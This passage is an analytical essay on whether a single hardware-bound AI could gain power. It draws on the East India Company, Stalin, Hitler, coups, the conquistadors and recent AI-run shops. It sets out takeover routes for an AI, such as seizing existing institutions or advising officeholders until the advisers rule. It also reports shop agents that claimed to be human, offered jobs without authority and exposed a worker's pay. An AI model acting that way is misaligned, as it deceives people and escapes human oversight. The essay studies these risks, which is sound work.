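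A shared culture reduces misunderstanding. Officers who attended the same academy and learned the same manuals can often guess what their general would want when his orders don't cover the situation. This training is slow, and it can teach subordinates a loyalty to their regiment or profession that outlasts their loyalty to whoever is in charge.

A leader can use all of these methods without being in two places at once, because he can pay commission through a clerk, hire strangers to inspect his managers, and leave the training to a school.

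### The East India Company

The English East India Company used all three methods, often badly, and still conquered much of India. It began on 31 December 1600, when Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. The charter also gave them the right to wage war there (Adam Dalrymple, *20 Facts About The East India Company*, 2019).

A governor and 24 directors ran the Company from London. They answered to the Court of Proprietors, a meeting of the shareholders, and ten committees reported to them, according to the encyclopedia article *East India Company*. The historian William Dalrymple puts their office's permanent staff at only 35 about a century after the Company was founded. The number grew later, but History Hit describes the Company as governing some 60 million people from a building five windows wide.

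The Company was never a single mind, so it shows how far delegation can reach rather than how far one person can. But individuals made some of its largest gains. Robert Clive had come to India as a clerk and turned out to be a good soldier. In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company's council at Madras sent Clive, who recovered it within months. He then made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's senior commanders, and with bankers who wanted the nawab gone.

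On 23 June 1757, near the village of Plassey, Clive faced an army of about 50,000 with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian soldiers in the Company's pay. Mir Jafar commanded a large part of the nawab's army and kept it out of the fighting. Siraj ud-Daulah fled, and Mir Jafar's side caught and killed him. Mir Jafar became nawab. He owed his throne to the Company and paid it enormous sums, and Clive personally received £234,000. Clive had needed to persuade only a handful of people, each of whom had something to gain.

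Another victory, at Buxar in 1764, led to the Company gaining the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. An ordinary firm can employ only as many people as it can pay from what they make, but the Company could now pay its soldiers by taxing the people they conquered. More soldiers brought more territory, which brought more taxes. According to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*, trade and land taxes together eventually paid for more than 250,000 men.

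History Hit gives the size of the East India Company's army in 1803 as 200,000, and *East India Company* gives it as 260,000. Both describe it as twice the size of the British Army. If each officer directs seven people, an army that large needs six or seven levels below its commander. Most of the soldiers were Indian, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. Many joined because the Company paid more regularly than other employers. In 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied.

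The Company's power was dangerous. A famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, and Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterwards, estimated that a third of the inhabitants had died. He reported that the Company had nevertheless collected more land revenue in 1771 than before the famine, and admitted that it had done so by violence.

The East India Company's directors in London could not stop their employees in India from doing things they had forbidden. A letter took about six months to reach India by sailing ship, so the directors could not have ordered or prevented the battle of Plassey. Even when written orders arrived in time, employees sometimes ignored them. Early in 1765 the council in Calcutta had new contracts from London that prohibited employees from accepting large presents from Indian rulers. Its members left the contracts unsigned, put a new nawab on the throne, and took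 large presents from him.

Parliament declared in 1784 that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, nevertheless conquered a great deal of India. The directors complained mainly about the expense, and the Company still held most of the territory he had won when he left in 1805.

These men were responding to their incentives. A junior clerk earned a few pounds a year and could make a fortune from private trade, so dismissal was a small threat. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, raised salaries steeply, which made it easier for administrators to stay honest, and banned them from trading on their own account. The Company also required its settlements to send copies of their accounts and minutes to London for auditing, though these arrived half a year late. In 1806 it opened a college in England to train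 its future administrators together. *Organizational structure and army of the East India Company* acknowledges that London had trouble enforcing its regulations, but treats the Company's survival for more than two centuries as proof that its structure worked.

Williamson's model treats any effort a subordinate doesn't put into the leader's goals as waste. In India, the East India Company's employees put much of that effort into making private fortunes and fighting unauthorised wars, so the directors' weak control did nothing to protect Bengal. An AI that hired thousands of unreliable people might likewise get little of what it wanted and still cause a great deal of harm.

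### Do leaders keep control of the organisations they head?

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that every large organisation ends up in the hands of a few leaders. He summed this up as "who says organization, says oligarchy". His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which was committed to equality and which he knew from the inside. Thousands of members cannot meet to decide every question, so they delegate to full-time officials, who become experts and control the party's money, newspapers and agenda. Most members are busy and fairly grateful, and few could do the job themselves. In time the officials come to care more about keeping the organisation and their posts than about its original purpose.

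If he is right, a hierarchy gives the person at its head labour and also makes that person hard to remove. This would help a leader who cannot be copied, even one who is not especially clever.

The best-known counterexample to Michels's iron law is the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two permanent parties competed in its elections, and members regularly voted out the leaders. The union had advantages that Lipset and his colleagues thought few organisations shared: printers spent a lot of their free time together in clubs that the leaders didn't control, local branches were strong, and an official who lost an election could return to a well-paid and respected trade. Their study therefore suggests that the law is a common tendency that members can resist.

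The East India Company also suggests that people several levels down may ignore leaders who are hard to replace. Its shareholders had limited control over the directors, much as Michels would predict, but the directors had limited control over Clive and Wellesley. Michels explains how leaders keep their positions, whereas Williamson's *a* measures what they can do with those positions.

### AI systems as employers

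Several experiments have given an AI system the role of employer. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI in real businesses, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money, sold tungsten cubes below cost when staff coaxed it, and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

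Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and better tools, including records of customers and item costs. It also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They also agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, and dropped it only when a member of staff told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

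The shop mostly stopped losing money, but Anthropic doubted that Cash deserved the credit, since Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers helped more, as did adding a separate agent for clothing and other branded goods, with its own tools and a clearly different job.

When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius also tried to hire that person as its security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

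Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, reviewed applications, chose the stock and set the staff's shifts. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, Luna was extremely lenient with its three human employees. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It excused 27 late arrivals, offered an employee an advance through a payment account it didn't have, and posted someone's salary where colleagues could see it. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one employee said.

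In August, Luna dismissed someone for the first time. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and forgotten it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and then consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

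The shop has not made a profit, but the size of the loss is unclear. Entrepreneur reports that Luna had lost $62,000 after four months, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports a month later that just over $60,000 was left, so one of them has probably mistaken the balance for the loss. etailment puts revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of running the AI at about the same. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

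A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm the same month did no better at first. Its agent, Mona, hired baristas and then ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The staff put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 in its first months, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. Andon Labs then switched Mona from a Google model to an OpenAI model, which reduced the orders.

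The weak points in these businesses were the AI's own memory and judgement, which Williamson's *a* doesn't measure. *a* was not low, since the staff mostly did what the AI asked and often repaired its mistakes. The AI's memory and judgement may improve quickly, as Claudius did within a year. The AIs' leniency may not last either, because Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says that more ruthless models made more money in other tests.

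Andon Labs did use more than one agent. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent had others under it for purchasing, customers and logistics, and that the lead agent itself advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Dividing the work is convenient, but one instance could have done each job in turn, as Claudius did when it ran the first shop alone. Adding a second instance as chief executive did not fix Claudius's mistakes.

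If filling a job takes ten half-hour interviews, one interviewer working around the clock would need more than nine years to fill 16,807 jobs. With a hierarchy, the leader interviews candidates for only seven jobs, which takes 35 hours, and each of the seven new managers then does the same one level down.

A fast machine might also supervise far more than seven people, since it could read every report and answer every message itself. With a span of 130, it would need only two levels to direct 16,900 people at the bottom. At *a* = 0.6, it would get the work of about 6,100 people, more than four times as much as a leader with a span of seven and five levels. Luna is still far from being able to do this, since it lost track of the rules for three people.

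The law was a more immediate obstacle than the number of instances. Andon Labs formally employs the workers in Luna's shop and guarantees their pay, and it has stepped in several times when Luna overlooked labour law. Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, the law required a human notary. In Sweden, most official business requires a digital identity, which Mona could not obtain. An AI without a company behind it would have to find people willing to sign for it, or pay workers who didn't ask who their employer was.

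## Taking over institutions that others built

Someone who takes over an existing organisation immediately gets the money, rules and staff that a founder would have to build up gradually. This is usually the quickest route to power, and the one where having only one body matters less than on the others.

### What comes with an office

The powers of an office belong to the position rather than to the person who holds it. The new head of a national tax authority can order an audit of a company she had never heard of a day earlier. Her predecessors won the budget, other people spent decades compiling the files, and the auditors are used to acting on letters signed by the head of the authority. If she resigned at noon, her orders would have no force that afternoon. Weber called this legal authority, and unlike charismatic authority, it can pass to someone else in a day.

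Officials' habit of obedience is probably more useful to someone taking over an institution than its money or files. A newcomer can borrow money and steal records, but getting fifty thousand officials used to following instructions from people they have never met takes a long time. Each official obeys partly because she expects her colleagues to, so the habit can survive a new boss whom nearly everyone dislikes.

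Offices also suit holders who cannot be in two places at once, because every past holder has had that limit. A private secretary decides which papers reach the minister, officials cut a 300-page report to two pages, and deputies go to the meetings she has no time for. If a hardware-bound AI somehow came to hold an office, these arrangements would make up for much of the disadvantage of not being copyable. A copyable AI would gain less from its copies here than in persuasion, because ten copies of the head of the tax authority would still share the authority of one official.

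An office also comes with limits. The law restricts what the holder can do, colleagues watch her, and whoever appointed her can usually dismiss her. To gain dangerous power, she would have to escape these limits, as Stalin and Hitler did in different ways.

### Stalin and the Party Secretariat

By 1922 the Communist Party had no real rivals in Russia and ran the state. Its Politburo, a small committee of leaders, decided policy, and its Secretariat handled the paperwork. On 3 April 1922 the party's Central Committee gave Stalin the new post of General Secretary, which his more famous colleagues don't seem to have wanted. He took over an organisation that others had built. The party's central staff had already grown from about 30 people in 1919 to about 600 in 1921.

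The most useful part of the Secretariat was a department that kept files on party members and decided who went to which job. It made more than 10,000 assignments in Stalin's first year. The historian Robert Daniels described the result as a circular flow of power. The Secretariat had a large say in who became party secretary of a province, and that secretary had a large say in which delegates the province sent to the party congress. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which elected the Politburo and the Secretariat. Stalin's subordinates therefore helped choose his superiors. The Central Committee also grew from 27 full members in 1922 to 63 in 1925, so he could add supporters without removing many members. Lenin had recommended enlarging it, partly to stop the leaders' quarrels from splitting the party.

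In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and might not use it carefully enough, and he asked his comrades to find a way to remove Stalin as general secretary. But strokes had left Lenin an invalid, and he died in January 1924. When the party's leaders read the notes to congress delegates that May, Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin keep his job because they were more afraid of Trotsky. By December 1925 they had changed their minds, and Kamenev told the next congress that Stalin was not the man to unite the party. The congress backed Stalin's side by 559 votes to 65. The party expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev in November 1927, and Bukharin, the last serious rival, lost his seat on the Politburo two years later.

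Historians disagree about how much of this Stalin planned. James Harris, who has studied the Secretariat's archives, thinks the department was too overloaded to pick thousands of people for their loyalty to Stalin. He argues that provincial secretaries supported Stalin because he protected them from rivals and critics. On this account, Stalin had less control over them, but he still won their votes through what his office could do for them.

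Stalin took about seven and a half years to defeat his rivals, working mostly from behind a desk. His police shot some 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938 alone, before he became head of the government in 1941. Being in one place hardly held him back, since the files and the telephone were there. An AI that advised a ruling party on appointments would be closer to Stalin's position in 1922 than an AI that commanded an army would be.

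### Hitler's 52 days

Hitler first tried to take power from outside the government. In November 1923 he led about 2,000 men through Munich, and the Bavarian police stopped them with a few volleys. Ten years later, his ministers commanded the police in most of Germany.

Hitler had become too popular to ignore, though he never won a majority in a free election. The Nazis received 37.3% of the vote in July 1932 and 33.1% in November. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 at the urging of Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who expected to control him. Hitler's first cabinet included only two other Nazis, and Papen reportedly told a worried acquaintance that he and his allies had hired Hitler.

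| Date in 1933 | What happened | What others had already built |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor | The office, and a practice of ruling by presidential decree |
| February | Hermann Göring, in charge of Prussia's interior ministry, enrols about 50,000 auxiliary policemen, mostly Nazi stormtroopers | A police force for three-fifths of the country, which Papen had seized from Prussia's elected government in 1932 |
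| 28 February | A decree suspends civil liberties, the day after a fire at the parliament building | The emergency powers in Article 48 of the constitution |
| 5 March | The Nazis win 43.9% of the vote and 288 of the 647 seats | The parliament |
| 23 March | Parliament passes the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94 | The constitution's own procedure for changing itself |

The Enabling Act allowed the cabinet to make laws without parliament, including laws that broke the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority. If all 647 deputies had voted, Hitler would have needed 432, and his coalition with the conservative German Nationalists had only 340. But the 81 Communists were in custody, in hiding or abroad, as were 26 of the Social Democrats. The Catholic Centre Party supplied most of the missing votes after Hitler promised to respect the rights of the churches. Stormtroopers crowded the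 hall, and only the Social Democrats voted against it.

After 52 days in office, Hitler commanded the civil service of a modern industrial state, and most of its members went on doing their jobs. A law of 7 April 1933 removed Jewish officials and political opponents, but few of the others resigned. When Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over the president's powers too, and the soldiers swore an oath to him by name.

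Hitler needed the Nazi movement to gain office. Hindenburg would not have appointed a man without millions of voters, and the stormtroopers made resistance frightening. Hitler therefore had to go through the slow process of persuading people before he could use the quicker method of taking over existing institutions. But a third of the voters and some 850,000 party members would not have been enough to run Germany. He also needed the railway clerks, judges and tax inspectors who had worked for his predecessors.

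### Obeying whoever others will obey

Officials who disliked Hitler still had to guess what the others would do. If a whole police force had refused its orders, it might have brought the government down, but a policeman who refused alone would lose his job or worse.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh uses the same idea to explain military coups in *Seizing Power* (2014). He thinks a coup is mainly a problem of coordination, more than a battle or a vote among the officers. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so they try to work out whom the others will obey, and they often go along with a side they don't much like.

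A simple version of this shows how little an officer's own politics may matter. Suppose that ending up on the losing side would cost him *L*, that he values loyalty to the government at *v*, and that he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Joining it costs him (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and opposing it costs him *pL* − *v*. He joins if

*p* > ½ + *v*/2*L*.

If defeat would cost him ten times what his loyalty is worth to him, he joins once he thinks the coup has a better than 55% chance. An officer who disliked the government just as strongly would join at 45%. Their opposed politics therefore shift the threshold by only ten percentage points, and a rumour could change *p* by more than that. Everyone is also guessing what the others will do, so a belief that the coup will succeed or fail can bring about that outcome.

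Senior commanders are more likely to succeed in a coup because they can more easily make their victory look inevitable. In Singh's data on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, those that began among the top commanders succeeded about two-thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for those that began in the lower ranks.

Spain's failed coup of February 1981 fits this account. Civil guards held the parliament hostage and one general put tanks on the streets of Valencia, while other commanders waited to see what would happen. Shortly after one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said that he had ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution. The coup was over by the next afternoon. The king had little formal power over policy, but because he spoke on television, each officer knew that the others had heard him too.

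An office gives its holder power partly because people already expect others to obey the new minister as they obeyed the last one. More copies would not help an AI much here, since one message that everybody believes is enough. The difficulty for an AI is that hardly anyone expects other people to take orders from a machine. This protects us at present, but the protection would weaken if people routinely followed instructions from AI systems at work.

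### Conquering an empire from the top

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research project AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three sixteenth-century cases of small groups taking over large hierarchies to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than the rest of it combined. He says that he is not a historian and that he finds the cases suggestive, but that they prove nothing about AI.

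Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. His expedition was illegal, and when the Spanish authorities sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. According to Kokotajlo, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors for the final assault in May 1521, so about 1% of the winning army was Spanish. Many of the local warriors came from peoples who resented Aztec rule.

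Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war in which the emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother. Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed him, killed his retinue and took him prisoner. The much larger Inca army nearby held back. For months the Spaniards gave orders through their captive. His subjects carried gold and silver across the empire for his ransom, and most accounts say that he ordered his brother's killing while captive. The Spaniards then killed Atahualpa anyway, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. They installed another emperor, Manco Inca, who later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the city.

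Afonso de Albuquerque had a more limited aim. He wanted Portugal to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by holding its most important ports, and he usually had about a thousand European soldiers. At Goa, which he captured in 1510, a local privateer called Timoji encouraged the attack, supplied about 2,000 men and received an office in the city afterwards. Afonso's attack on Aden failed in 1513 and the Red Sea route stayed open, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Afonso had completed his plan by that year.

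Atahualpa's capture is the clearest example of someone taking over a hierarchy by controlling its leader. People who would never have obeyed a Spaniard still obeyed their emperor while Pizarro held him prisoner, and the better the Inca chain of command worked, the more useful he was as a prisoner. The East India Company later got a similar result in Bengal by putting its own candidate on the throne. Cortés and Pizarro also relied on the authority of their own king. Kokotajlo thinks their claim to represent a powerful king may have been what got them an audience.

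Places without a single ruler were harder to take. A reader of the essay pointed out that in parts of Africa and Brazil, where there was no central government to seize, local people sometimes played the Europeans off against each other. The Maya of Yucatán, who were also divided, defeated the first Spanish attempts to conquer them.

### Did Cortés rule through Moctezuma?

In Kokotajlo's summary, Cortés took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him. That would resemble Pizarro's seizure of Atahualpa at Cajamarca. Matthew Restall (2020), a historian of colonial Latin America, rejects this account in *The Murder of Moctezuma*. He argues that Moctezuma never surrendered, and that the Spaniards did not put him in chains until open war broke out in May 1520, or perhaps a month later. Moctezuma died at the end of June, about a day before the Spaniards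 fled the city. Restall thinks they murdered him along with the other captive lords. In his view, Cortés and his captains invented the surrender of November 1519 to make their invasion look lawful.

Restall goes further and argues that Moctezuma was using the Spaniards, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of his book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, which has the same title. About 250 Spaniards survived to enter Tenochtitlan, many of them badly injured, and for nine months they lived in palaces near the emperor's zoo and gardens. Restall suggests that Moctezuma had added them to his collection. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, chose the route to the capital and organised the massacre at Cholula on the way, which Cortés later described to the king as his own preventive strike.

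The theory about the collection is a guess at the emperor's motives, so it is harder to establish than the doubts about his surrender. Those doubts are serious because the story of the surrender originates in a letter Cortés wrote to a king whose forgiveness he needed. Mexico is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer can rule an empire by holding its emperor captive. Peru is better evidence, although few contemporaries recorded the last days of Inca rule.

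### Disease, steel and cunning

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that the conquerors succeeded mostly because Europeans brought diseases to people who had no immunity to them, an explanation that Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* had made famous. Kokotajlo replied that disease had no part in Afonso's victories. In Mexico, he said, smallpox arrived with the force that came to arrest Cortés, killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and still left him a huge army to fight through. He thought the epidemics mattered mainly because they caused chaos that a small force could exploit. He once added the caveat that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories.

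Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* gives disease a larger role. In a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he attributes the conquest to disease, disunity among the native peoples and Spanish steel, and says that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. This explanation fits Mexico and Peru better than Kokotajlo's reply does, but it doesn't explain Afonso's success.

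Disease also did political damage. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor, after less than three months on the throne. The Inca civil war began after the emperor Huayna Capac died, possibly in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Both deaths left the succession open or disputed, and at such times people are least sure whom everyone else will obey.

Kokotajlo argues that the Europeans' technological lead was real but too small to explain everything. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them. He thinks they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests. Restall agrees that guns counted for little, because they were scarce and the powder got damp, so a soldier was lucky to fire once before using his gun as a club. But he considers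 the steel sword decisive in combat, because a Spaniard with one could fight for hours and suffer only light wounds.

The argument that the conquistadors won through cunning is weaker if many similar expeditions failed. Kokotajlo says that there were not many failed attempts behind their few successes, whereas Restall says that the failures outnumbered the successes. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books, describes one failure. Although Pedro de Alvarado was a veteran of Cortés's campaign, he failed when he set out in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. He lost many of his people in the snows of the Andes and found that another Spaniard had got there before him.

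The eight books also give much of the credit for the strategy to other people. Dyck says it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of great empires. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians he reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of Mexico, some of whom found the Spaniards useful. Restall now regrets his phrase "native allies" because local leaders often proposed the alliances. He also thinks that Cortés was mediocre before and after Mexico, and that the captains made the important decisions together.

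Afonso's case needs yet another explanation. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century, according to the London Review Bookshop's page for his book *Empires of the Weak*. In his account, they deferred to the strong states of Asia and Africa, and dominated the sea largely because those states cared little about it. If he is right, Afonso took something that the most powerful rulers nearby were not trying hard to keep.

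If the historians are right, Cortés's conquest shows little about what one brilliant mind can do. Kokotajlo replies that if the conquerors had no special cunning, bringing down an empire takes even less than he supposed. This is partly convincing. Cortés's men needed to be useful to one side in a quarrel, the Tlaxcalans, and later to be strong enough to break their promises to them. They did break those promises, but they could do so because ships kept bringing more Spaniards. A single hardware-bound AI that made itself useful to one side in a modern conflict would have no such reinforcements unless its makers kept building machines that took its side.

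### Taking over or scaling up

Critics say Ord is wrong to describe Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as scaling up from the power of one person. None of the three was among the great intellects of his time. Hitler was a skilled orator, Stalin was a skilled administrator, both were good at intrigue, and Genghis Khan could lead men in war. They used these talents to gain control of the German government, the Soviet government and the Mongol tribes, all of which already existed.

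This is mostly right as history. Genghis Khan is a partial exception, because he broke up many of the old tribes and regrouped their people into units of ten, a hundred and a thousand under commanders he chose. He also took far longer than Hitler, spending decades on alliances, betrayals and defeats before an assembly recognised him as ruler of the steppe in 1206. Taking over an existing hierarchy may take a few weeks, compared with most of a lifetime to build one.

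The objection does weaken Ord's step from these three men to far more intelligent machines, because the men also needed an opportunity. Hitler would probably have remained a noisy opposition politician without the Depression and Papen. Stalin's cleverness could not have produced a vacancy for him if the Central Committee had picked someone else in 1922.

The objection that powerful people took over institutions built by others does not show that AI is safe, and it makes AI that cannot be copied look more dangerous. If powerful people had to build their organizations from nothing, an AI that could not copy itself would be at a serious disadvantage, because it would have to recruit and train a replacement for every missing copy. An AI that takes over an existing institution gets thousands of workers with it. Copying therefore matters least on the route the critics describe, and the world has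 many more institutions to take over now than it had in 1206.

Other people can block this route. Hindenburg could have refused to appoint Hitler, and the Central Committee could have followed Lenin's advice to remove Stalin as General Secretary. An AI faces a greater obstacle than either man did, since almost every country's laws reserve public office for humans. It could get around this by advising someone who holds office. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

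Human servants have taken over institutions from the people they served. In the Frankish kingdom, the mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household, and by the end of the seventh century they were running the country while the kings kept the title. In 751 one of them, Pippin the Short, sent the king to a monastery and took the crown. Earlier kings had let his family run the palace, so they did not need to take it by force.

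### Authority that people hand over

Governments and companies have begun to give AI systems authority voluntarily. In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system called Diella, which would take charge of public contracts and keep them free of corruption. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he kept the legal power.

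Diella is a single named system with a recognised place in a government, which is closer to holding office than any AI had come before. But an AI that assesses bids is only as independent as the people who write its instructions allow. The person most likely to gain power from it is whoever controls it, because they can steer a contract to a friend and say the AI chose it. A month after the announcement, Rama joked that Diella was pregnant with 83 children, an assistant for each of his party's members of parliament. Copying would make those assistants much cheaper to produce, but awarding contracts might need only one fast instance.

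Anthropic has handed over more of its real work to Claude. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The word "led" needs some caution, because people still supervised the work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Even so, a change that large in six months shows how quickly an organisation can hand over work when the system is good at it and the managers are in a hurry.

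However, the figure is poor evidence about a single system, because it adds up the work of many instances of Claude. One hardware-bound AI could perhaps lead a project or two. That might still be influential if the project was to design the AI's successor, but it would not amount to a quarter of a large laboratory's research.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control this way without any AI plotting to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, among other roles. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content.

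As AI systems do more of the work, better and more cheaply, institutions depend less on people. A company that keeps people in charge on principle loses business to one that does not, and a government that taxes machines has less need to please voters. These changes reinforce each other, because companies that need fewer workers can spend more on lobbying, and weaker governments regulate them less. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. By the time people want their influence back, they may no longer have anything the institutions need.

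Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition constrains even the owners of AI systems, since an owner who overrules a better-informed system too often will fall behind one who doesn't. If the owners did keep control of systems that do as they are told, they would gain whatever everyone else loses, which would be an old-fashioned concentration of power among humans and bad enough. I don't think the owners' loss of control is inevitable, because governments have restrained competition before, for example by limiting working hours. But it is at least a plausible account of how a large number of obedient machines could leave nobody in control.

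This process can happen without a dominant system, but a single hardware-bound AI could not cause it. Millions of them might, if factories could build enough devices. Each one would have to learn its job separately, through the slow teaching that Hinton describes, so replacing people would take longer and save less money than it would with AI that can be copied. Voters and governments would have more time to notice what they were giving up.

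## What has limited powerful individuals: dependence, removal and death

A ruler who has gained followers, employees and offices still depends on the people who carry out his orders, and some of them are close enough to remove him. If none of them does, he grows old and dies. These limits have ended nearly every tyrant's rule, and a hardware-bound AI would share only some of them.

### Why the few need the many

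The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, thought nothing more surprising than how easily the few govern the many. The governed are always stronger if they act together, so he concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. He meant people's beliefs that the government benefits them, that it has a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. Hume thought that fear and the hope of reward also help rulers, but only once some of these beliefs are in place. A tyrant whose only authority was fear would have to frighten everyone himself, and "his bodily force can reach but a small way". An emperor might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

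Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French magistrate, argued that a tyrant "has only two eyes, only two hands, only one body", so he relies on his subjects to spy and fight for him. He wrote that if they stopped supporting the tyrant, he would fall like a statue that has lost its pedestal, without anyone having to attack him.

A tyrant depends on people's obedience, but anyone who stops obeying alone is likely to end up in prison. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, La Boétie traces "the mainspring and the secret of domination" to a few men close to the tyrant who profit from his rule, rather than to his sentries. Each of these men has followers who also profit, so thousands of people have a reason to keep the tyrant in place.

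The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu quickly lost the support he depended on in December 1989. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), describes how the government called a rally in Bucharest so that Ceauşescu could condemn some riots. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to clear the square, but protests spread across the country and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a short military trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

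### Guards and informants

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. This happened in both of Hume's examples. Rome's Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax in 193 and then auctioned the throne. The mamluks, slave soldiers who served the sultans of Egypt, killed one of them in 1250 and soon ruled the country themselves.

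Suppose a ruler's army has strength *m*. Each year, rebels or foreigners overthrow him with a probability of 12%/*m*, and his own army does so with a probability of 3% × *m*. With *m* = 1, the two risks add up to 15%. Quadrupling the army cuts the outside risk to 3% but raises the inside risk to 12%, so the total is still 15%. The total is lowest at *m* = 2, where he still faces a 12% risk every year.

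Rulers divide their forces to avoid being overthrown. Saddam Hussein kept Iraq's regular army, its Republican Guard and several security services apart, so that each could watch the others. This makes a plot harder to organise, but it also makes the army worse at fighting.

A ruler also needs to know which of his guards are loyal, but the more people fear him, the less willing they are to tell him what they think, so he can't tell how much support he has. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Suppose a ruler suspects that 30% of his generals are disloyal. All the loyal generals applaud his speeches, but so do 95% of the disloyal ones, because they are frightened. When he sees a general applaud, he should lower his estimate of the chance that the man is disloyal only from 30% to 29%. If the disloyal generals were less afraid and only half of them applauded, the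 same applause would lower it to 18%.

People who fear a ruler hide bad news from him. In 1958, during Mao's Great Leap Forward, China announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, almost twice the real one, because local officials were afraid to report less. The state took grain from the villages as if the figures were true, and tens of millions of people starved over the next few years. Poor information kept Mao from getting what he wanted from the economy, but it made his power more deadly, and he remained party leader until he died.

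### Removal by insiders

Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
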